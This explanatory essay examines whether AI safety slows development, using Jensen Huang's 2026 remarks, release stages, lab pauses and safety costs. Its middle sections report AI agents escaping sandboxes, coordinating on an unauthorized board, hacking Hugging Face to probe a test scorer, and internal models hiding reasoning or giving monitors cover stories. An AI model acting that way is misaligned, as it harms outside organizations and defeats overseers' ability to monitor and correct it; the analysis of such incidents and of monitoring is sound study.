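# Whether AI safety and development speed are a real trade-off, and how market incentives affect the timing of release

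## The claim that speed and safety are a false choice

AI safety work is what a company does to keep an AI model from causing harm, such as testing it for dangerous abilities, training it to refuse certain requests, and monitoring how it behaves in use. This work takes time, staff and computing power. A company could instead use those resources to make the model more capable, or skip the work and reach customers sooner, which is why people speak of a trade-off between safety and speed. Whether the trade-off is real depends partly on engineering (how much time safety work adds) and partly on economics (whether taking longer helps or hurts the company).

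The question became a public dispute in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an essay urging frontier developers to pace their work. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and pacing means deliberately raising that capability more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. In *保安全还是保速度？* ("Protect safety or protect speed?"), the Chinese business journalist 吕 (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among Amodei's supporters, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang among his opponents. Huang, who was chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia until he resigned on 12 November 2026, went further than most of the objectors by denying that there was any trade-off between safety and speed.

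### What Huang said

On 15 September Huang spoke at Dreamforce, the yearly conference of the software company Salesforce in San Francisco. *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, had interviewed Amodei on the same stage earlier in the keynote. Huang said of the choice between speed and safety, "It's a false choice. You could definitely have both at the same time." TechRadar's *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'* (2026) also quotes him calling safety "job one" and "an engineering problem". He advised developers to "run as fast as you can", but to "take a pause and make sure you get it right" if the company feels out of control or the product is not going to be safe.

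Business Today also quotes his rule for companies that lack confidence in what their product does or in its safety: "then don't release it". He thinks this needs no legislation because "the market forces are already there". He told CNBC that the proposed AI rules were "completely unnecessary" and pointed to existing laws on product reliability, according to BolNews' *AI Safety*. Origo's *Nem látja a világvégét a mesterséges intelligencia miatt az Nvidia vezére* (2026), a Hungarian news report, summarizes his underlying view that AI is hardware and software that people made, not an independent mind, so it needs no legal system of its own.

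Three days later, Huang spoke to CBS News, which headlined its report *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"*. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges rapid AI development despite safety concerns* quotes him more fully as saying, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else". In the same excerpt, Huang said that companies "never should ship products before they're ready" and that nobody expects them to.

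The longest statement of the claim came on 23 September, when Huang spoke with Ezra Klein of The New York Times for nearly two hours on a podcast. "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product," Huang said. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he thinks developers will listen because a company that ships an unsafe product faces civil and possibly criminal liability. It follows that he wants to keep those laws at full strength. Amodei had asked for a waiver of antitrust law (the law against agreements between competitors) so that AI companies could work together on safety, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that AI firms, which he did not name, asked for shields against liability. Huang opposed both kinds of relief. "When you're asking for regulation, don't ask for relief of the current ones," he said, according to the transcript quoted in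 CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*.

He rejects a body of law aimed at AI as such, but not all rules. He told Klein that he would add regulation for particular products that contain AI, such as robo-taxis, and he backed outside safety auditors.

One of Huang's remarks in the Klein interview is hard to square with the rest. He said that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification (checking that a design works) and 20% into the design itself, whereas most AI laboratories put 80% into capability. He expects the laboratories' balance to flip, and thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. These are his own round numbers, and Dina gives no other source for them. But if they are roughly right, the market forces that are "already there" have so far led most laboratories to favor capability, a balance that Huang expects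 to reverse.

The dates make it doubtful that Huang changed his mind during the month, though Dina (2026) argues that he did in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Dina reasons that Huang's earlier advice to pause when out of control was close to what advocates of pacing want, and that "irrespective of anybody else" is the opposite. But Huang gave that advice at Dreamforce only three days before the CBS excerpt appeared, and he was even stricter in the Klein interview five days after the excerpt. A more consistent reading is that he sees full speed as normal and a pause as the exception, with each company judging for itself when to pause.

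### Who gains from which answer

Nvidia sells developers the processors they use to train and run their models, and the leading developers buy enormous quantities. Stricter regulation could therefore slow Nvidia's growth. Origo makes this point and fairly adds that it does not refute Huang's argument. But Huang's support for the argument is weak evidence that it is true, since the head of Nvidia would have reason to make it either way.

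The day before Dreamforce, Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles when he took a phone call from Trump and told him, "We're not going to let that happen, sir." 吕 interprets "that" as a slowdown of AI, but according to BolNews, Trump was worried about people who oppose building data centres. The difference matters little to Huang's company, which supplies hardware for the data centres where AI models run.

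Nvidia now has an interest in safety too. In September it bought Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, for about $13 billion. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked into the site in July, and Nvidia would now bear some of the damage if that happened again.

The advocates of pacing have interests of their own. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei asked for common standards and permission to coordinate. Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry's largest firms shape the rules to suit themselves. As 吕 explains the suspicion, a high safety threshold costs a company with vast computing power and a large legal staff relatively little, but may keep a start-up or a university out of the field.

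The same share sales also give developers a reason to move faster. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, which they can justify only with better and better models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then put his company's offering on hold. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and the frontier developers have to earn a profit on that money. A speaker's financial interests therefore don't always favor one side. The head of a frontier developer who calls for a slower pace may be seeking protection from smaller competitors, but is also arguing against what the company's investors are paying for.

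### Development speed and speed of release

Huang's advice to go as fast as possible concerns development speed, and the advice never to ship early concerns release. Development speed is how fast a developer raises the capability of its models, whether or not anyone outside uses them. Release means making a model available to some or all people outside the developer. Internal use falls between the two. The developer's own staff run the model for research, coding or testing, either before a release or without one.

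A developer can slow either development or release without slowing the other. Suppose a company finishes a model in March, holds it back until September for tests, and trains a stronger one in the meantime. The tests delay the release by six months but don't slow development. Zuckerberg says Meta delayed the release of its Muse AI tools for safety reasons, without any government telling it to.

The reverse is also possible. A company could stop training stronger models and keep providing existing ones to new customers. Amodei told Benioff that if development froze today, people would be getting only 5 to 10% of the value that present models could give them. The figure is a guess, and Amodei has a commercial interest because he sells such models. If it is even roughly right, a company could still gain a lot of business without training stronger models.

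Separating development speed from release speed clarifies where Huang and his opponents disagree. Pacing is a proposal about development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave stricter advice about development, telling Mills that the top companies should not put their computing power into improving models at all. Huang's "Don't release it" is a rule about release, and a developer could follow it while privately raising capability at full speed. Only his exception, the pause for a company that feels out of control, applies to development.

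Altman said that OpenAI now draws up a full safety plan before it starts any large training experiment that might raise capability sharply. This check can delay development itself, whereas a developer that leaves the safety review until just before release has already built the capable model.

### Four terms from economics

Huang's appeal to market forces rests on ideas that economists use for every industry, and ordinary cases show them best.

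External harm is harm to people other than a company and its customers, and the company doesn't pay for it. If a bar plays loud music until three in the morning, the owner makes money and the drinkers enjoy themselves, but the family upstairs can't sleep and the owner pays them nothing. Similarly, an AI model could harm a hospital if a stranger used it to break into the hospital's computers.

Liability is the part of a harm that the company has to pay for. A roofer drops a slate on a parked car and does $5,000 of damage. If a court orders him to pay $3,000, his liability is $3,000 and the other $2,000 is external harm. If the car's owner never learns whose slate it was, the liability is zero and the whole $5,000 is external. For harm to outsiders, then,

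harm to outsiders = liability + external harm,

and a roofer who looks only at his own accounts will take precautions against the first term on the right and ignore the second.

First-mover advantage is the extra market share a company keeps because it released before its rival. For example, one café in a new railway station might open a month before another. The second café's coffee is just as good, but by the time it opens, many commuters have a loyalty card for the first café and a habit of going there. The customers who stay for those reasons are the first café's advantage. If they had all been willing to switch on the first morning, the second café would have lost only a month's takings by opening late. The size of the advantage therefore largely determines how much money a company loses by waiting.

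In a race to the bottom, rivals each cut testing or safety effort because the others do, though all of them would be better off if none did. For example, suppose two courier firms inspect their vans every morning. One drops the inspection, delivers an hour earlier and takes some of the other's customers, until the other drops it too. Both firms then have about as many customers as they started with, but more crashes.

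### Four claims in one

Huang presents four claims as a single piece of common sense, but each can be true or false regardless of the others.

1. The developer decides the release date. "Don't release it" is useful advice only to someone with a free hand. The test is what a company really controls when it holds a model back, and what the safety work and the waiting cost it in time, money and usefulness of the product. A decision that would ruin the company is free only on paper.

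2. The serious harm comes only after release. Holding a model back protects outsiders from what happens afterwards and from nothing else. The test is whether models have done damage during training, testing or internal use. Klein raised exactly this with the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment, and Huang answered that laboratories must contain their tests or close.

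3. Customers, investors and courts punish unsafe products. The test is how much of a harm comes back to the developer as lost sales, dearer capital or damages, and how much stays external. Zuckerberg holds a version of this claim, in which laboratories that neglect trust fall behind.

4. Rivals do not force anyone's hand. Here one can compare how long it pays to test with a competitor close behind and with none, then ask whether competitors can slow down together, and then look at what competition has done to safety work so far.

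The remedy depends on which of the four fails. If serious harm can occur before release, delaying the release does not prevent that harm, even if the developer is willing to wait. If courts and customers miss most of the harm, waiting would help, but the developer has little reason to do it. If a rival is ready to take its customers, a developer may have good reason to want more testing but still lose by being the only one to do it.

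Huang's opponents believe the industry is in that last situation. More than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter saying that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. On this view, every developer might prefer a slower race, but whichever slows first mostly loses its place to the others. 吕 calls this a typical prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best move leaves all of them worse off. When Klein put the letter to him, Huang rejected the premise and said that nobody is pushing the laboratories to ship untested products. He may well be literally right, but the pressure the signatories describe can arise without anyone pushing, because customers buy whichever model is better that month.

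## What a developer controls by holding back a release

A developer releasing a model decides separately who may use it, what they may use it for, and who holds a copy of its weights. Huang's rule against shipping a product before it is ready makes these sound like one decision. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. As long as only the developer has them, everyone else has to send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can refuse those requests.

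### From internal use to published weights

The most restrictive option is to use the model only inside the company. The company can then switch it off at any time without disrupting customers. It learns whatever its own staff notice, which can be a lot. For example, OpenAI described a new model that worked on tasks for much longer than its predecessors. When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox (an isolated environment for running software safely), they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

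Companies do not always finish testing a model before their staff start to use it widely. At least one developer told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment.

A developer can next give a few vetted partners access, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Claw Times, Anthropic kept it from the public because the model could find software security flaws on its own. Network defenders and attackers both want to know about such flaws, so it matters a great deal who gets the model first. Anthropic can close a partner's account and knows whom to ask if something goes wrong, but it can't take back what the partner has already learned.

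In return, the developer sees how specialists use the model in real work. That same month, OpenAI offered a cybersecurity model to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers, with wider access to follow. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI had designed the model to interfere less with legitimate work, after partners complained that earlier models sometimes refused questions that could serve either defense or attack. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported that Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

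With paid access, a developer sells the use of a model to many customers but blocks some requests. It can tighten the filters overnight, close accounts or substitute a weaker model. It also learns from the requests what customers want and how some of them try to get around the filters. But withdrawing the model becomes harder once other businesses have built products that fail without it.

OpenAI combined vetting with paid access for GPT-6 Astra. In August, it found evidence that the model might have reached "Critical", the top level of cybersecurity risk in its safety rules. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model would be available soon, but that at first only a group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Wider defensive use would follow through the Daybreak Blue program. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies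 from OpenAI's trusted-access program, and that OpenAI declined to name the companies.

TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that the rollout began with vetted participants, which frustrated other users, and that Altman apologized and promised broader access soon. Customers wanted the product sooner, although Huang is right that nobody was asking OpenAI for an untested one. OpenAI also had a financial reason to widen access. Fortune reported that the company sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

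Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and to developers through its programming interface. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) lists the model's risk levels as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It is also OpenAI's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters for dangerous requests. A Critical rating therefore does not keep OpenAI from selling a model, and the company relies on safeguards to stop dangerous uses.

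General access opens a model to anyone who makes an account, often for free. The developer still holds the weights and can change or withdraw the model, but it knows little about who is using it. In return, it sees the model used in far more conversations. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of finding the failure, whereas ten million public conversations a day would produce about ten failures daily. The developer would discover the problem quickly, but members of the public would be harmed by it.

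Publishing the weights is the widest form of release and the only one a developer can't reverse. People download copies, run them on their own machines and can retrain them to comply with requests that the original refuses. The developer can't close these users' accounts, add a filter to their copies or see what they are doing. It may learn from researchers who study the model and publish their results, but criminals won't disclose how they use it.

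OpenAI moved through several of these stages in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). In February it published a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the full model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, let outside research groups study the full model, and published that too in November. By then, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate how credible the models' texts were. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next largest, which was already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI also said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It therefore had some reason in November, which it had lacked in February, to think that releasing the full model would add little danger.

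A developer can also decide not to release a model at all. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. This is good evidence for Huang's claim that a developer can simply decline to ship, since OpenAI held the model back despite having customers and a planned release date.

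The delay to customers was short, though. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the company's new frontier model. If it replaced the shelved model, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than OpenAI had planned, depending on the intended October release date. A developer loses much less by giving up a release when the next model is nearly finished.

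### Whether harm waits for release

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, when nobody outside OpenAI was using them.

OpenAI was testing how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them without the usual safety guardrails because it expected them to stay inside a sandbox, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. By 4 July, their activity had caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI later reported that it opened a security incident on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it knew of, and resumed the tests.

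Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these tests broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

On 26 August METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. On this account, the agents used Hugging Face's computers to pursue a good score and were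 not trying to harm the company.

OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the incident that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The outage came a week before the attack, when the company could still have stopped, but it chose to continue after repairs. A rule about release would have changed nothing, because OpenAI was still only testing the model, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes as unreleased.

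Other developers had similar accidents. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that Meta's models had also got into outside organizations during evaluations. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

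By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number is hard to interpret as a measure of harm, because unauthorized activity could mean anything from an unwanted visit to a break-in, and OpenAI counted every organization it had informed, whether or not it had suffered a loss. But the number makes the Hugging Face attack look less like an isolated event.

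OpenAI's written rules account for this kind of harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the High level of risk. At the Critical level, it requires them during development too, "irrespective of deployment plans". *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate precautions: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale after release.

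Before July, OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate for the risk. The company concentrated on internal deployments and on the largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the stricter system that followed. Automatic detectors now monitor all tool-using training and evaluation of models at or above a certain capability, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is critical and staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

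Withholding a model still helps even when tests can go wrong. In July all the agents belonged to OpenAI, which could shut them all down once it knew what they were doing. If OpenAI had published the model's weights, thousands of strangers could have used it to attack targets of their own, and nobody could have shut down every copy. Withholding therefore greatly reduces misuse by outsiders, but it does much less to prevent a model from causing damage while its developer is running it. To reduce that risk, the developer has to improve its containment or stop running the model.

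### Huang's answer on containment

When Klein asked Huang about the Hugging Face attack in their September interview, Huang said it revealed two engineering problems, as Dina reported. One was containment, since testers have to isolate their agents properly. The other was alignment, by which he meant making clear to the software what it must not do in pursuit of a goal. If a developer said it could not contain its experiments, Huang said, "I think the answer is that we have to shut the labs down." His reasons, as quoted in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026), were that the damage to humanity would be too great and that the company would face enormous liability.

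Huang concedes that a model can do intolerable damage before anyone releases it, so holding back the product can't be his whole safety rule. He also accepts that for some dangers the right response is to stop development, as the strictest advocates of pacing want. He therefore disagrees with them mostly about a factual question, whether developers can contain their experiments.

Huang states the condition in absolute terms, imagining a developer who says that there is "just no way" to contain a test and that the model "will get out". No developer has said that, and in 2026 many tests stayed contained while some did not. If each large test has a 1% chance of an escape (an illustrative figure, since no one has published a real rate), a developer that runs 100 of them has about a 63% chance of at least one escape (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). That developer could truthfully say that it contains 99% of its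 tests and still expect to harm an outsider eventually, and Huang's condition does not settle whether its laboratory should close.

He also leaves open who decides. In the same interview he said, "These are companies with agency," and argued that a chief executive who believes a product is unsafe has complete power not to launch it. That may be true of a launch, but an escape can happen without anyone's approval, and in July OpenAI did not find out until a week after the attack had ended. A company can act on its own judgment that a test is out of control only if it notices in time. Outside auditors, which Huang supports, would help if they could inspect tests and internal use as well as finished products.

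His view that containment is an engineering problem has some support. After a second escape in September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and it fixed the ways out they found. The company also said it had found no way out to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and it doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit. Still, we would expect such a report if better engineering were making escapes more difficult.

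On 22 October, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems they had done earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two organizations had not verified the repairs.

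### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

If developers have to stop running a model they can't contain, it matters whether they are able to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped partially and briefly in 2026.

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed the blocked work case by case and restarted some of it under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task and training strengthens whatever scored well, so the model often acts on its own with tools. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring.

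When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company moved safety and alignment research to the more secure environments first, so that this work could resume before the rest. According to *Path to Astra*, it restarted the large run on 28 August.

Anthropic reported on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

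Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. On 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI had already reduced the number of connections through which a model might escape, but had kept some for uses such as logging and authentication. After the incident, the company paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and internal work in which those models used tools.

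This second pause lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, after the exercise in which OpenAI's agents attacked its own defenses. According to Business Standard, the company said the agents had found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of the remaining connected services. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without any internet access, and intends to continue doing so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

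| Developer | What it stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Training resumed with more isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic reported the measures on 31 August |
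| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |

These pauses support Huang's description of "companies with agency". No law forced OpenAI to stop, and it stopped development as well as delaying products, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pauses are weaker evidence that developers will stop early enough, because each one followed an escape, and the one time OpenAI had a clear warning in advance, on 5 July, it went back to testing. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to restart, and the next escape came about three weeks after it restarted its largest run.

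We also can't learn much about a long stop from a pause of a few weeks. A company can use an 11-day pause to do security work it needed to do anyway, and its customers can keep using the existing models. Stopping for a year while a competitor carried on would be a very different decision.

### Models that employees do not want to release

By late November Anthropic and OpenAI were training again, but some of their employees doubted that the companies could ever safely release the resulting models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem,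 while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

To indicate how capable the internal models are, Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years.

Mills does not name her sources, and "many employees" could mean a large or a small share of each company. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a journalist. But neither company denied the substance of her reporting. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said the hardest safety work was still ahead.

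Researchers have relied on models to write out their reasoning before they act, so that a person or another program can check it for signs of rule-breaking. The article's most troubling claim, attributed to Mills's sources, is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning entirely or produce a cover story for the people monitoring them. If that is right, developers might learn less than they used to from keeping a model inside the company for another six months of observation. They would still have complete power to withdraw the model, but poor information for deciding whether to do so.

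One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently and give outsiders only limited products for business, science or mathematics that draw on them. This would make it harder for customers to misuse the models. But staff would still be running the most dangerous models, and fewer outsiders could see what those models can do. Business Today's *Stop training new models* notes that researchers also see risks in internal testing and use. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A developer can also hold back before there is a model to release, as Anthropic did when it delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security.

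### How long withholding lasts

A developer decides how long to keep its own model back, but it doesn't decide when somebody else will offer an equally capable one. Suppose a company withholds a model for *H* months, and after *L* months another developer makes a similar model available without the same restrictions. The public gets protection from that capability for whichever time is shorter:

protection = min(*H*, *L*).

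If *L* is three months, withholding a release for a year protects people no longer than withholding it for three months, but the company loses nine more months of sales.

GPT-2 is an early example. In August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced the model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, published their own reproduction of the full version. OpenAI withheld the original for more than two months after that, but this could not stop people from obtaining a similar model.

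Models with published weights matter most here, because nobody can restrict them afterwards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that these open-weight models lagged behind the best models by about three months on average. It combined many test results into one capability score and measured how long open-weight models took to match each score the leading models had reached. A year earlier, Epoch had used other methods and estimated a lag of about a year. Both estimates predate Mythos Preview and the Astra models, so we can't use them to predict exactly how long the 2026 restrictions will remain effective.

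The lag for a withheld model could well be longer than three months, because competitors can't study it or train their own models on its answers, as they can with a model that is on sale. An average over general abilities may also be a poor guide to a particular danger. An open-weight model could match the leader's score through better mathematics and writing while remaining much worse at breaking into computers, or the other way round.

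Competitors with closed models can also shorten the period if they are less strict about access. Within days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, OpenAI was planning its own restricted cybersecurity product. By September, about five months after the announcement, OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra, which had very strong cyber capabilities, though it reserved the most advanced cybersecurity uses for vetted customers. Anthropic's decision still had some effect because OpenAI kept similar restrictions, but a single less cautious competitor could have ended that effect much sooner.

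Even a short delay can be valuable if people use it well. If a company gives defenders a model three months before attackers can get anything similar, the defenders have that time to find and repair flaws in their software. A hospital that can install the repairs in a week gains a lot from this head start, but one that takes a year to update its systems will still be exposed when the three months end.

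## What safety work costs in time, money and usefulness

Besides delaying a release, safety work can make a model less useful, for example by leading it to refuse requests it should have answered. Researchers call all such costs the safety tax, or alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, defines it as the extra cost of building an aligned system (one that does what people intend) instead of an unaligned one. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. If the tax is at its maximum, a developer can align the model only by giving up all of its performance.

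### Four kinds of cost

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by Jan Leike, then one of the leaders of OpenAI's alignment team, separates lost performance, development expense and time to deployment. For a product on sale it helps to separate the cost of running a safeguard too, which gives four costs:

- Calendar delay is the number of days between the release date with the safety work and the date without it.
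- Diverted work is the staff time and computing power that would otherwise have gone into something else.
- Running cost is the extra computing for each query, which the developer pays for as long as the model is on sale.
- Lost usefulness includes harmless requests that the model refuses and problems that it could solve before its safety training but no longer can.

A developer can measure the tax of a single safeguard by comparing the same model with and without it, keeping everything else the same. The developer should also record how much harm the safeguard prevents, because a filter that blocks nothing isn't worth using even if its tax is zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that one must fall when the other rises.

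Leike suggests a way to express lost usefulness in money. Suppose a model answers a little worse after safety training, but does as well as before if it answers every question twice and a program picks the better answer. The developer then needs twice the computing power per question, which makes the tax 100%. If the model needs four attempts, but only on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%, since the developer pays for three extra attempts on those tasks. (Leike gives 40% for this case because he counts all four attempts.)

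A safety method can do well on one measure and badly on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates methods by how soon they could be ready, how much they cost and how well the resulting AI performs. It offers a guess that training advanced AI to have human values would be fairly cheap and would hardly reduce performance, but would take longer to get working than other methods. A developer might accept that delay if it has no close rival, but might not if it expects a rival's release next month.

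### When testing delays a release

Safety work delays a release only when it takes longer than the other work going on at the same time. Suppose a company has trained a model and needs six more weeks to build the product around it, with billing, documentation and an app. Safety tests take four weeks, and another team runs them in parallel. Each fault that the tests reveal takes three more weeks to fix and retest. If the safety work takes *S* weeks in all and the product work takes *P* weeks, then

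delay = max(0, *S* − *P*).

| Faults found | Safety work | Product work | Delay to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | None |
| One | 7 weeks | 6 weeks | 1 week |
| Two | 10 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |

The first fault delays the release by one week because two of its three weeks fit into the time the company needed anyway. The second fault delays it by the full three weeks. This assumes the team fixes one fault after the other. If it found both in the first round and repaired them together, the total delay would be one week.

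The company doesn't know in advance how many faults it will find. Suppose the chance is 50% for none, 30% for one and 20% for two. The expected delay is then 1.1 weeks (0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4), because finding faults pushes the release back but finding none doesn't bring it forward. A manager who planned for the average of 0.7 faults would expect 6.1 weeks of safety work and almost no delay.

The delay in this example also depends on how long the product work takes. If AI tools cut that work from six weeks to three, the same four weeks of tests will delay the release by a week, even if they find no problems. The tests are no slower or more expensive than before, but the company will start to see them as an obstacle. It could avoid the delay by shortening the tests, but it would learn less from them.

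In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model trains, for about a month, according to its post of 31 August. Staff had been producing environments faster than reviewers could check them, and the company used the freeze to rebuild its review process. Automatic monitors could flag a bad environment, but a person had to decide what to do about it. During the freeze the company flagged more than 10% of its environments for broken tasks or for rewards that a model could earn by cheating. The post doesn't give the effect on any release date, and a company can keep training on its existing environments while it stops adding new ones.

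Practice can shorten safety work. Leike recalls that alignment training for GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, and that the company could later produce a fairly good result within three by reusing data and software. He doubts this will continue indefinitely, since people can't easily judge a model's answers to problems that are too hard for them, and developers will need new training methods for those problems.

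### Staff and computing power

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the classic case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

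The final training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 1.6% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 itself had needed. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.) Leike's rough guess is that the whole project, including staff and contractors, cost 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop, so computing was a small part of the total. He adds that most of the cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger. If so, safety takes up a smaller share of the budget as models grow.

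In early April 2026, before the accidents of that summer, Anthropic concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defenses. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training new models, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

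Not all of that should be counted as safety work, though. Reliable servers and privacy for customer data are part of what Anthropic sells, and a company protects its model weights partly because they are its most valuable property.

### What safety training does to reasoning

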